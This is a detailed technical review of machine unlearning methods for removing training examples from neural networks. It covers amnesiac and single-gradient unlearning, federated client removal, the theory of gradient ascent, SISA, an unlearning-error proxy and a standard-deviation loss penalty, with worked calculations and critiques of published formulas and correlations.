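The 1% limit allows very few deletions. With 50,000 training images and batches of 32, an epoch has about 1,562 batches. Each image is in one of them, so sixteen deletions use up the 1%. Subtractions made at different times add up, so the limit applies over the model's whole life unless the owner fine-tunes it between deletions.

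On smaller datasets, a single deletion can exceed the limit. Becker and Liebig (2022), in *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained a five-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images for 50 epochs, with 20 different random starts. Amnesiac removal of one image cut average accuracy on the remaining training images from 1.00 to 0.60, and removing ten cut it to 0.19. Retrained models stayed at 1.00 in both cases. Each epoch had only 32 batches, so removing one image undid about 3% of the updates. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with batches of 64, removing one image undid about 6%, and accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.11, barely better than guessing among ten classes.

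Becker and Liebig point out that subtracting more and more updates moves the weights back towards those of the untrained network. The retrained model has different weights, since it has learned from all the other examples. This suggests another reason a membership attack might find nothing after the subtraction. Such attacks rely on signs like confident predictions, and a damaged model makes few of them.

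### Protecting the other examples

One way to limit the damage is to subtract less. In *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, Gogineni and Nadimi (2024) set part of each update to zero before saving it. They cut most heavily in the network's early layers, which detect basic features that all classes share. When they removed one MNIST digit from three networks, accuracy on the other digits was 52% to 68% with the full updates and 94% to 98% with the reduced ones. Accuracy on the removed digit fell to zero with both. On CT scans of 11 organs, accuracy on the remaining organs was 10% to 17% with the full updates and 75% to 87% with the reduced ones.

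Gogineni and Nadimi used batches of 128, and practically every shuffled batch of that size contains a 3. Subtracting every affected update would have returned the networks almost to their random starting weights, with an accuracy near 10%. The reported 52% to 68% therefore suggests that the MNIST test undid only part of the training, or that the batches were not well mixed. The method also can't separate the removed example's share of an update from the other examples' shares. It subtracts less of both, which protects accuracy but doesn't necessarily bring the weights closer to those of the retrained model.

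Separate records would solve this problem. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes amnesiac unlearning for training that takes one example per update, so that subtracting an update doesn't directly affect any other example. The researchers mainly wanted to let a company prove to a user that it carried out an agreed removal procedure, and they built a cryptographic protocol for this. The user can't check this by inspecting the weights, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

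The owner can make a similar correction with ordinary batches if they saved every update. Adding the updates to the starting weights in order recovers the weights at each step. The owner can then calculate the gradient of $x^*$ alone at each of the $m$ steps that used it, and add back only those gradients. This takes $m$ gradient calculations and a copy of the example. It removes the example's direct contribution exactly, provided that each example has its own gradient, which is not the case with batch normalisation.

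### How much there is to store

ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. At four bytes per weight, one copy of the network or one update takes 44 MB. Thudi and colleagues' five-epoch run had 7,812 steps, so a full record of its updates would take about 344 GB, compared with about 0.15 GB for the CIFAR-10 training images. Training for 50 epochs would bring the record to 3.4 TB.

| Version | Storage besides the final model | Work for one deletion | Error in the direct contribution |
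|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-weight gradient | 44 MB | 1 gradient | Treats every epoch like the start of training |
| Updates of whole batches | 344 GB and the batch log | 5 subtractions | Also removes other examples' gradients |
| One saved update per example | 11 TB | 5 subtractions | None |
| Gradients recalculated from saved updates | 344 GB and the batch log | 5 gradients | None without batch normalisation |
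| Final-weight gradient | None | 1 gradient | Much too small for examples the model fits well |

The batch log is tiny by comparison, with about 250,000 example numbers. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that the updates can take a lot of space, but argue that mass storage usually costs less than retraining. Model size and training length don't change this comparison much, because storage and computation both grow with the number of weights and the number of steps. Larger batches make storage cheaper relative to retraining, since each saved update represents more computation, but each update also includes more examples that should be kept.

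Saving only the updates that might be needed can still take a lot of storage. If 1% of the images come from people who may ask for deletion, and the batches are random groups of 32, about 27% of batches contain at least one such image, and the record would take about 95 GB. Putting those images together in the same batches would reduce it to about 3.5 GB and avoid removing the contributions of other people's images along with them, but it would make the training order less random.

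The record also contains traces of personal data. Becker and Liebig note that the owner can discard an update after subtracting it. But the updates from later batches remain on file, and the deleted example influenced those too.

### Removing a client in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current weights, each client trains on its own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. In the basic form, the server receives each client's update separately, so it may already hold the record that amnesiac unlearning needs.

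If client $c$ has weight $p_c$ in the average and sends the update $\Delta_{r,c}$ in round $r$, the server can remove the client by subtracting its share of every round:

$$w'' = w_R - \sum_{r=0}^{R-1} p_c \, \Delta_{r,c}$$

where $w_R$ is the model after $R$ rounds. Each update comes from one client's data, so the subtraction takes out no other client's contribution. It does leave the others with too little weight. With ten equal clients, each has a tenth of the average, but after one leaves, each of the other nine should have a ninth. The server can correct this by dividing their contributions by $1 - p_c$.

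The indirect error remains, because the other clients started every round after the first from weights that client $c$ had helped to set. The server also can't use these records to remove a single photograph, since a client's update mixes the effects of all the data that client trained on. Some systems encrypt the updates so that the server can recover only their sum, which rules out the method. A server that does receive separate updates has to store them, and 100 clients training ResNet-18 for 100 rounds would produce 440 GB.

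### Which gradient did Thudi and colleagues use?

Thudi and colleagues derive the starting-weight version, but the formula in their experimental procedure takes the gradient at the final weights. To measure verification error, they trained a model on a series of batches, trained it again without the first batch, $B_0$, and compared the result with

$$w'' = w_t + \frac{\eta}{b} \nabla L_0(w_t)$$

The formula omits the number of epochs because the comparison run skips the batch only once. Its scale is also unclear. If $L_0$ is the average loss on the batch, as in the paper's definition of an SGD step, then SGD moved the weights by $\eta$ times the gradient of $L_0$, but the formula adds back only $1/b$ of that.

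The reference to the final weights may be a misprint for the starting weights. Thudi and colleagues' discussion supports both readings. They write that their method requires no storage, which is strictly true only of the version that uses the final weights. But they also contrast it with amnesiac unlearning, which they say does not depend solely on the starting weights and the order of the data, and this implies that their own method does. The released code would settle the question, but this account relies only on the printed formulas.

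How to read the results depends on whether the experiments used gradients at the starting weights or the final weights. Since $B_0$ was the first batch, its gradient at the starting weights is exactly the one SGD used, so adding it back would have reversed that step perfectly and tested the method in its most favourable case. If the experiments used the final weights, their verification errors are for a different method from the one derived. Thudi and colleagues' proof about distributions of weights would not cover that method either. They exclude amnesiac unlearning from the proof because it uses weights from the middle of training, which can differ considerably between runs because of numerical noise, and the same objection applies to the final weights.

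### When final-weight gradients vanish

Adding back the removed example's gradient, computed at the final weights, is one step of gradient ascent, a weight update meant to raise the loss on that example. Many other unlearning methods take several such steps.

Training has already made these gradients small, which limits the correction. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to that class. In a ten-class model, the slope goes from about $-0.9$ before training, when $p$ is around 0.1, to $-0.001$ when $p$ reaches 0.999. Memorised examples are among those the model fits best, so the correction can be smallest for the examples that most need removing.

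*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) considers a model that reproduces the label of every training example exactly. If the loss on each example is lowest at an exact fit, as it is for squared error, every example's gradient is zero at the final weights. The paper proves that a method that changes the weights only by these gradients leaves the model unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds. Multiplying the gradients by a matrix, such as an inverse Hessian, makes no difference.

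Real models rarely fit perfectly, so repeated gradient ascent does eventually move them, but it can move them far in the wrong direction. Block and colleagues trained a small network on points from a sine curve plus some false points, then used gradient ascent to try to remove the false ones. Over 20 trials, the network's median largest deviation from the sine curve was 3.56 after 10 epochs of ascent, 27.7 after 100, and 1,700 after 1,000. Each ascent step makes the fit worse, which makes the next gradient larger.

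### When one step provably works

A second theoretical result from 2025 seems to show the opposite. In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) proved that a single ascent step of the right size succeeds, in a specific sense, for certain networks that classify all their training examples correctly. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Training adjusts only the hidden layer and uses the logistic loss or the similar exponential loss.

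Neither loss ever reaches its minimum. However large the margin is, increasing it lowers the loss a little more, so the gradient shrinks without becoming zero. Earlier work had shown that long training with very small steps brings the weights close, in direction, to a form that can be written as

$$w \approx \sum_{i} \lambda_i \, y_i \nabla N(x_i; w)$$

where $N(x; w)$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$ and the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative numbers. The final weights are thus approximately a sum with one term per training example, and removing an example means subtracting its term.

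The loss gradient points along that term, but its length is wrong. It equals $\ell'(q)\, y \nabla N(x; w)$, where $\ell'(q)$ is the slope of the loss at the example's margin $q$. Melamed and colleagues therefore choose the step size

$$\beta = \frac{\lambda}{|\ell'(q)|}$$

The small slope cancels, so the step subtracts exactly $\lambda\, y \nabla N(x; w)$. For the logistic loss, the slope's magnitude is about 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10, so removing a term with the same $\lambda$ takes a step size about 6,000 times as large at a margin of 10.

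The two theorems are compatible. In both settings, the loss gradient is the slope of the loss multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. Under squared error and a perfect fit, the slope is zero, so no step size can bring the example's term back. The slope under the logistic loss is small but nonzero, so a large enough step makes up for it. The output gradient is available in both cases, and Block and colleagues base their unlearning method on output gradients for the retain set.

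The positive result also requires the examples to be nearly orthogonal, meaning that the inner product of any two is close to zero, so that subtracting one example's term hardly changes the network's output on the others. For 10 examples and 100 hidden units, the theorem's bound on these inner products is at most 0.0000025. Random vectors of length 1 have inner products of around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so they would need more than a hundred billion coordinates to satisfy it. Two photographs of cats have a far larger inner product, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary image data, although its bound may be much stricter than necessary.

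The theorem's definition of success is also limited. It requires the corrected weights to point in nearly the same direction as some set of weights that approximately has the form above for the retain set. This condition is necessary for matching a retrained model, which also has that form, but it is not sufficient, because a network can have many such solutions and the corrected model may be close to a different one. Linear classifiers have only one such solution, and for them Melamed and colleagues show that the corrected and retrained weights point in nearly the same direction.

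None of this supports the final-weight version with its usual factor of $\eta m / b$. That factor doesn't depend on how small the slope has become, so it removes too little of a well-fitted example's influence. To use the theorem's step size, a developer would have to estimate $\lambda$ for the example. This is easy for a linear classifier on nearly orthogonal data, where $\lambda$ is close to one divided by the example's squared length, but it is an open problem for a deep network.

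### Comparison with retraining part of a model

Thudi and colleagues compare the resources their method needs with those needed by SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), a version of the exact scheme described earlier, with one sub-model for each block of data. SISA also divides each of its $S$ blocks, or shards, into $R$ slices, adds the slices to training one at a time, and saves the sub-model before each addition. To delete an example, the developer restores the copy saved before its slice was added and retrains only that sub-model from there.

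Thudi and colleagues give SISA's cost as at best $2S/(R+1)$ of a full retraining. This can't be right as printed, because it makes deletion more expensive as the number of shards grows. The intended formula is probably

$$\frac{2}{S(R+1)}$$

which follows if each stage trains for equally long on all the slices added so far. The last stage then takes $2/(R+1)$ of the sub-model's training, and the sub-model takes $1/S$ of the total. This is the best case, in which the example is in the last slice. For an example in a random slice, the developer has to repeat about two thirds of the sub-model's training on average. With 20 shards of 50 slices, a deletion takes 0.2% of a full retraining at best and 3.4% on average.

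Thudi and colleagues estimate that their correction takes $1/N$ of the computation of a full retraining, where $N$ is the number of training steps, typically about 100,000. This estimate favors SISA in the comparison, because a training step computes a gradient for every example in the batch and the correction needs only one. Even so, SISA's best case would match it only if $S(R+1)$ reached 200,000, for instance with about 447 shards and as many slices. Each sub-model would then train on only 112 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and accuracy already suffers with far fewer shards.

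SISA takes far more computation than adding back a single gradient, but it needs less storage than amnesiac unlearning. Twenty shards of 50 slices require 1,000 saved copies, which take 44 GB for ResNet-18, an eighth of the space needed to record five epochs of updates. SISA also produces a model that has never trained on the deleted example, so there is no verification error. Its advantage shrinks when many requests arrive together, because they fall on different shards. For example, 20 random deletions would affect about 13 of the 20 sub-models.

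## Predicting the error before any deletion

A developer can't measure verification error without retraining the model. Thudi and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that depends only on the original training run and tends to be high when verification error is high. They call it the unlearning error. It estimates the size of the curvature sum, the part of the expansion that single gradient unlearning leaves in the model.

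### From the curvature sum to one number

The derivation keeps only the part of the curvature sum that contains $\eta^2$:

$$\eta^2 \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} H_i \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} g_j$$

To avoid calculating it exactly, Thudi and colleagues make three simplifications.

"Unrolling SGD" starts with the inner sum, which adds up the gradients of all the batches before step $i$. If the weights had moved from $w_0$ to $w_t$ in a straight line at constant speed, they would have covered $i/t$ of the distance by step $i$. The inner sum then becomes $\frac{i}{t}(w_t - w_0)$, which requires only the first and last weights.

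Every Hessian now multiplies the same direction. A matrix can lengthen a vector by at most a factor called its largest singular value. For a symmetric matrix such as the Hessian, this is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring its sign. With $\sigma$ for the highest such value over all the batches, and with $1 + 2 + \dots + (t-1) = t(t-1)/2$, the length of the whole expression is at most

$$\eta^2 \cdot \frac{\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2}{t} \cdot \sigma \cdot \frac{t(t-1)}{2}$$

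A single unusually curved batch would set $\sigma$ for the entire run, so Thudi and colleagues replace this maximum with the average over batches, $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$. After cancelling $t$, the unlearning error is

$$e = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \eta^2\, \sigma_{\text{avg}}\, (t-1)\, \lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2$$

Using the average turns the upper bound into an estimate. For a run of 1,001 steps with a learning rate of 0.01, an average singular value of 10 and a distance of 2 between the first and last weights,

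$$e = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.0001 \times 10 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 = 1.0$$

The unlearning error is zero if training takes a single step or the loss has no curvature, and in both cases single gradient unlearning is exact. Longer training usually raises $e$ because $t$ grows and the weights move further from their starting point. Because the formula does not include the removed example, a developer can calculate $e$ before anyone asks for a deletion, but the result is the same for every example.

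### A missing factor

The straight-line step gets the scale wrong. SGD moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradients, so the sum of the gradients is $1/\eta$ times as long as $w_t - w_0$. Including this factor changes the estimate to $\frac{1}{2}\eta\,\sigma_{\text{avg}}(t-1)\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2$, which is 100 in the example above.

The one-weight model confirms this. When it trains on 4, 1 and 2 with a learning rate of 0.1, its curvature sum has size 0.086. The curvature is 1 and the weight moves by 0.614, so the published formula gives 0.006 and the corrected one gives 0.061. The corrected estimate is still below 0.086 because the 4 came first, which made the gradients add up faster at the start than they would at a constant rate.

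If all the runs in a comparison use the same learning rate, the missing factor would scale every result equally, so omitting it leaves correlations unchanged. If the learning rates differ, omitting it makes low learning rates look better than they are. For example, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps takes the weights along roughly the same path and leaves the corrected estimate unchanged, but it halves the published $e$.

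The correction helped the one-weight model only when the product $\eta\,\sigma_{\text{avg}}(t-1)$ was below about 0.69, and in the example it is 100. The corrected estimate is half this product times the distance the weights moved, so the $\eta^2$ part could be up to 50 times as long as that distance.

### Measuring the curvature

The distance, the learning rate and the number of steps are easy to record, but the average singular value takes more work. Thudi and colleagues calculated it with *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019), a software library for studying the curvature of neural networks.

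The library uses power iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 5, the vector's component along the first eigenvector doubles relative to its component along the second each round, which makes a factor of 32 after five rounds. Once the vector settles, the amount by which the Hessian stretches it is the largest singular value.

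For each multiplication, the software computes the gradient, takes its inner product with the vector, and differentiates the result. Yao and colleagues say this takes about as much computation as calculating one gradient.

The developer can save work by measuring only some of the steps. In a run of 7,812 steps, measuring every hundredth step with 20 products each time takes about 1,560 products, a fifth of the number of gradient calculations. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) describes saving more work by starting each measurement from the eigenvectors found in the previous one. Since these change slowly, one to three rounds are usually enough, which would reduce the extra work to about 3% of training at most.

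The formula doesn't specify the weights at which to compute the Hessian. The derivation uses the starting weights for every Hessian, but Thudi and colleagues plot the Hessian's largest singular value throughout training, which suggests that they measured it at the current weights. The two choices can give very different values, because curvature usually rises a great deal during training.

The same model's unlearning error can also change with the number of examples the developer uses to compute the Hessian. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) trained image classifiers with SGD and squared loss and found that the largest eigenvalue of a mini-batch's Hessian typically settles just above $2/\eta$, or about 200 at a learning rate of 0.01. The largest eigenvalue for the full dataset stays below $2/\eta$, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* says this gap is wider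 for smaller batches.

If $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ reaches $2/\eta$, the corrected estimate simplifies to $(t-1)\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2$. For 7,812 steps, that is 7,811 times the distance between the initial and final weights. This is too large to be a useful prediction of how far the unlearned model will be from the retrained one, so the evidence for the unlearning error has to come from experiments.

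### How Thudi and colleagues tested it

The tests compared unlearning error with verification error for the image classifiers ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Another test used DistilBERT on IMDb film reviews.

Each test had two phases. The researchers first trained a model for $N$ steps, then treated the resulting weights as $w_0$ and trained for another $t$ steps. To get the comparison model, they repeated the second phase from $w_0$ without the first batch. They computed the unlearning error from the second phase alone.

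They summarised the results with Pearson correlations, which are 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

| What varied | Model and data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the second phase, $N = 0$ | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.934 |
| Length of the second phase, after 80 epochs | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.967 |
| Strength of the SD penalty | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.96 |
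| Strength of the SD penalty | VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| Strength of the SD penalty | DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.998 |
| Several settings at once | Both classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 0.90 |
| Several settings at once | Both classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 0.88 |
| Several settings, amnesiac unlearning | CIFAR-10 | 0.91 |
| Several settings, amnesiac unlearning | CIFAR-100 | 0.81 |

The SD penalty is a loss term that keeps the weights closer to where they started. The tests with several settings covered 160 combinations of classifier, penalty strength, batch size, length of the first phase and number of examples in the Hessian. The amnesiac version covered 104.

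Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning error is a good proxy for verification error. This has some support, at least for ranking similar training runs. They also take the correlations as evidence that the derivation holds across architectures and datasets, despite its approximations. That doesn't follow, because much simpler quantities would probably have produced similar correlations.

### Two quantities that both grow

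In the tests of training length, the researchers took measurements during a training run, every 400 steps in the first test and every 100 in the second. Unlearning error rises during training because its formula contains $t$. Verification error also tends to rise, since the original and comparison models keep drifting apart. Any two quantities that rise over time will correlate strongly, even if they have little to do with each other.

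The statistician Udny Yule described this problem in 1926. His best-known example, retold in *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016), is a correlation of 0.95 between the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate in England and Wales from 1866 to 1911. Quantities without a steady trend can have the same problem if each value builds on the last, as the weights do in SGD. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) shows that the problem also affects distance correlation, which detects curved relationships as well as straight ones.

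A correlation of 0.967 is therefore much less impressive than it sounds. Over a long run, the number of steps and its square have a correlation of 0.968. If verification error grew with the square of training time, a developer could match the reported result by counting steps, without measuring curvature. A stricter test would compare the changes in the two errors from one measurement to the next, or check whether $e$ predicts verification error better than $t$ does.

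For example, the two can differ if the one-weight model trains on the 4 first and then on a long series of 2s, with a learning rate of 0.1, and the developer removes the 4 using its starting gradient.

| Steps after the removed example | Verification error | Unlearning error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.261 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 0.398 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.400 | 5.0 |

Between 50 and 500 steps, the unlearning error grows tenfold while the verification error hardly changes. This happens because $t$ keeps growing after the weight has stopped moving. Neural networks rarely converge this completely, so the effect would usually be weaker for them.

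### What the penalty tests add

The tests that varied the SD penalty are more convincing on this point. For DistilBERT, the second phase always lasted one epoch, so the correlation can't come from training length. But these tests mainly check one factor in the formula, the distance from $w_0$ to $w_t$. In the image classifiers, Thudi and colleagues found that the penalty greatly reduced this distance but hardly changed the average singular value. With $\eta$ and $t$ fixed, almost all the variation in $e$ comes from the distance.

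The distance should predict verification error, because the original and comparison models start the second phase from the same weights and can't end up far apart if neither moves far. A developer could probably rank these models almost as well by the distance alone, but Thudi and colleagues do not report how well that ranking would do.

The 160 combinations are the best test of the curvature factor because they include different classifiers and batch sizes. However, $e$ also varies with the number of examples used to calculate the Hessian, which probably weakened the correlation because that number doesn't affect the model or its verification error. With correlations of 0.90 and 0.88, unlearning error accounts for about 82% and 78% of the variation in verification error, so two models with similar unlearning errors may still have noticeably different verification errors.

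### Scale

The DistilBERT results show how much the two errors differ in size. Each row is a model with a different penalty strength, and the first row is the baseline.

| Unlearning error | Verification error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 85.10 | 4.35 | 19.6 |
| 85.89 | 4.27 | 20.1 |
| 71.73 | 3.43 | 20.9 |
| 31.98 | 1.57 | 20.4 |
| 8.91 | 0.57 | 15.6 |
| 5.60 | 0.43 | 13.0 |
| 2.57 | 0.48 | 5.4 |

One reason for the gap is that $e$ estimates the whole curvature sum, including the effects of the retain set's batches on each other, most of which remain after retraining. Only $t-1$ of the $t(t-1)/2$ products in the $\eta^2$ part, or a fraction $2/t$, involve the skipped batch. One epoch of this training was about 1,563 steps, so if all the products were equally large, the skipped batch would account for 0.11 of the 85.1. But restoring the missing factor of $1/\eta$, with a learning rate of 0.01,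 would raise the 0.11 to about 11, the same order of magnitude as the measured 4.35.

Applying both changes to the formula gives a rough estimate of $\eta\,\sigma_{\text{avg}}\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2$ for a single batch, leaving out a factor of $(t-1)/t$ that is close to one. The number of steps now affects the estimate only through the distance $\lVert w_t - w_0 \rVert_2$. Nobody appears to have tested this version, and it still gives the same estimate for every batch.

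The ratio also changes, staying near 20 for the first four models and then falling. From the fifth model to the last, unlearning error drops by 71% but verification error drops by only 16%, and between the last two models verification error rises. The correlation of 0.998 mostly reflects the large differences between weakly and strongly penalised models. A straight line fitted to the seven points would predict a verification error of about 0.19 even at an unlearning error of zero. Some of this may be rounding noise.

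A developer who wants a prediction in units of verification error could fit such a line to a few small models, retraining each one to measure its verification error. The line would apply only to similar models with the same learning rate, and it would be least reliable for models with a low unlearning error, which developers would most want to use.

### What the tests removed

The comparison models in these tests skip a batch at the start of the second phase, but when $N$ is large, they have already trained on the same images many times in the first phase, so they are not retrained models in the usual sense. In the test that began after 80 epochs, the skipped batch would have been roughly the model's 81st pass over those images. The test measures how well the correction reverses that one extra pass, but to fulfill a deletion request, a developer would have to reverse all of them.

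The test that started from random weights avoids this problem only briefly. Its second phase lasted five epochs, and the comparison model skipped the batch only once, so it trained on those images in every later epoch. With batches of 32, an epoch is about 1,562 steps, so only the first three measurements compare the corrected model with one that had never trained on the images.

The tests also removed one batch at a time, so they can't show what happens with larger forget sets. Mu and Klabjan proved bounds on the distance between unlearned and retrained weights, and those bounds are proportional to the share of the data removed. Unlearning error has no term for that share, so it would be the same for one deletion or a thousand.

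### Does the correction matter to the result?

The correction may have been too small to affect the measurements. The step counts for DistilBERT imply a batch size of 16. With the printed factor of $\eta/b$ and a learning rate of 0.01, the correction would be as long as the verification error of 4.35 only if the batch's gradient at the final weights had a length of about 7,000. Even if the correct factor is $\eta$, the gradient would need a length of 435, which is implausible for a classifier that already fits its data well.

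The measured verification error was therefore probably close to the distance between two uncorrected runs, one with the batch and one without it. This would also explain why amnesiac unlearning gave such similar correlations. If that test skipped a single batch too, the method subtracted one update, which is also tiny compared with the distance between the runs.

On this reading, unlearning error predicts how strongly a small change early in training affects the final weights. This is useful because a correction the size of one training step can't undo a large drift. But a correlation across settings doesn't show whether the correction helped in any of them, since the correlations would look almost the same if it made every model slightly worse. Testing whether it helped requires a comparison with the uncorrected model.

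### Predictions for individual examples

An erasure request concerns particular examples, and a single figure for the whole training run can't tell an ordinary cat photograph from a memorised one. Pan, Ying and colleagues, in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, propose a score for each example, which they call unlearning gradient sensitivity:

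$$\text{UGS}(x) = \lVert H^{-1} \nabla \ell(x; w_t) \rVert_2$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the whole training set at the final weights. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how far the final weights would move if the example had been left out of training. This estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards around it. Inverting the Hessian directly is infeasible for a large network, so Pan and colleagues approximate the result with random vectors.

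UGS estimates how much of an example's influence there is to remove, while unlearning error estimates how much remains after the single-gradient correction. UGS also has the problem that gradients at the final weights can vanish, so it is zero for an example that the model fits perfectly.

Pan and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent correlations between how easily a model learned an example and how hard the example was to remove, so a developer can't identify difficult deletions just by noting which examples the model learned slowly. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, examples that contributed heavily to the steepest directions of the loss tended to be harder to remove, with a correlation of 0.57. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) also scores examples before any removal, using signals from inside the model, and notes that most earlier indicators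 of difficulty require running unlearning first.

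## Training the model so that later removal is easier

A developer can train a model so that later corrections for deleted examples are more accurate. The unlearning error is proportional to the number of training steps, the average curvature of the loss and the distance the weights travel, and Thudi and colleagues tried to reduce all three. The learning rate also affects the error, but lowering it doesn't really help because training then needs more steps.

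### Fewer steps and a better starting point

The simplest option is to stop training earlier. When Thudi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the unlearning error rose almost linearly over five epochs, so halving the number of steps roughly halves it. The drop in accuracy depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 reached 77.7% after 10 epochs and 82.1% after 40, so stopping at 10 would have lowered accuracy by more than four points. ResNet-18 reached 77.1% after 10 epochs and was no better after 50, so the last 40 epochs only increased its unlearning error.

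Pretraining makes a short training run more useful. The developer first trains on public data, then fine-tunes on the data that people may want removed, so the correction has to cover only the fine-tuning. DistilBERT, pretrained on general text, reached its best accuracy on film reviews after three epochs of fine-tuning. However, as Thudi and colleagues point out, there may be no public dataset that is free of future deletion requests.

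### Weight decay

Weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of the weights, pulls them towards zero rather than towards their starting values, which are usually not zero. Small final weights can therefore have moved a long way during training. For example, a weight that starts at 3 and ends at 0 has moved by 3.

Thudi and colleagues tested several strengths of the penalty, $\lambda$. The table gives unlearning errors on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in brackets.

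| $\lambda$ | ResNet-18, from random weights | ResNet-18, after 20 epochs | VGG-19, after 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 161 (76.6%) | 109 (79.1%) |
| 0.001 | 613 | 205 (76.1%) | 138 (80.2%) |
| 0.01 | 703 | 421 (67.7%) | 347 (79.9%) |
| 0.1 | 2,093 | 87 (78.0%) | 176 (80.9%) |

The strongest penalty multiplied ResNet-18's error by 14 when training started from random weights. The curvature of the loss may be part of the reason. In a layer followed by batch normalisation, halving the weights leaves the normalised output unchanged but makes the loss four times as curved with respect to those weights.

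Thudi and colleagues do not discuss one exception. After 20 epochs, the strongest penalty nearly halved ResNet-18's error and slightly raised its accuracy. After 40 epochs, it cut the error from 153 to 101 and raised accuracy from 76.9% to 81.3%. This did not happen with VGG-19 or on CIFAR-100, so weight decay does not reliably make removal easier, but it is worth testing on a particular network. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights would be more direct, but Thudi and colleagues do not report testing one.

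### The standard deviation loss

Their own proposal acts on the model's outputs. A classifier produces one score $z_k$ for each of its $c$ classes and converts the scores into probabilities. The standard deviation (SD) loss adds a penalty on the spread of these scores around their mean $\mu$:

$$\ell_{\text{SD}} = \ell_{\text{CE}} + \gamma \sqrt{\frac{1}{c} \sum_{k=1}^{c} (z_k - \mu)^2}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

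With two classes, let $a$ be the score of the correct class and $b$ the other score. Both lie $|a-b|/2$ from their mean, so that is the standard deviation. Writing $s = a - b$ for the gap, the loss becomes

$$\log(1 + e^{-s}) + \frac{\gamma |s|}{2}$$

Without the penalty, no finite gap is best, so the weights have a reason to keep moving for as long as training lasts. With the penalty, the slope for positive $s$ is $-1/(1+e^s) + \gamma/2$, which is zero at

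$$s = \ln\left(\frac{2}{\gamma} - 1\right)$$

This holds for $\gamma$ below 1. The best gap is 2.94 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 1.10 at $\gamma = 0.5$. At the best gap, the model gives the correct class a probability of $1 - \gamma/2$, which is 95% for $\gamma = 0.1$ and 75% for $\gamma = 0.5$. If $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the best gap is zero, which gives the two classes equal probability.

A smaller gap needs less movement. Suppose the scores are $a = w_1 \cdot x$ and $b = w_2 \cdot x$, training uses the single example $x$, and the scores start out equal. The shortest pair of updates $u_1$ and $u_2$ that produces a gap of $\varepsilon$ is

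$$u_1 = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\lVert x \rVert^2}\, x, \qquad u_2 = -\frac{\varepsilon}{2\lVert x \rVert^2}\, x$$

and the squared distance travelled is

$$\lVert u_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert u_2 \rVert^2 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2 \lVert x \rVert^2}$$

The paper prints both updates with the same sign, which would make the gap zero, and puts $\lVert x \rVert^2$ in the numerator of the squared distance. For an example of length 1, the weights have to move a distance of 2.08 at $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.78 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

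This analysis fits the image experiments less well. With $c$ classes, the best output gives every class the same score once $\gamma$ reaches $\sqrt{c-1}$, which is 3 for CIFAR-10 and about 10 for CIFAR-100. Thudi and colleagues used $\gamma$ from 1 to 20 on CIFAR-10 and from 50 to 250 on CIFAR-100, so nearly all values were above the threshold, but many of the models still classified well. Tiny gaps between scores may have been enough, since accuracy depends only on which score is highest. The paper also uses the same symbol for probabilities and scores, so the penalty may instead have acted on the probabilities. In that case the best probability for the correct class would be $3/\gamma$ on CIFAR-10, or 60% at $\gamma = 5$, which is easier to reconcile with the results.

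### What the penalty achieved

Thudi and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 for 10 epochs and measured the unlearning error over one more.

| $\gamma$ | ResNet-18 error | ResNet-18 accuracy | VGG-19 error | VGG-19 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132.5 | 77.1% | 141.7 | 77.7% |
| 1 | 101.8 | 74.5% | 123.2 | 76.8% |
| 5 | 98.3 | 73.2% | 113.3 | 77.2% |
| 10 | 90.7 | 69.1% | 107.9 | 74.1% |
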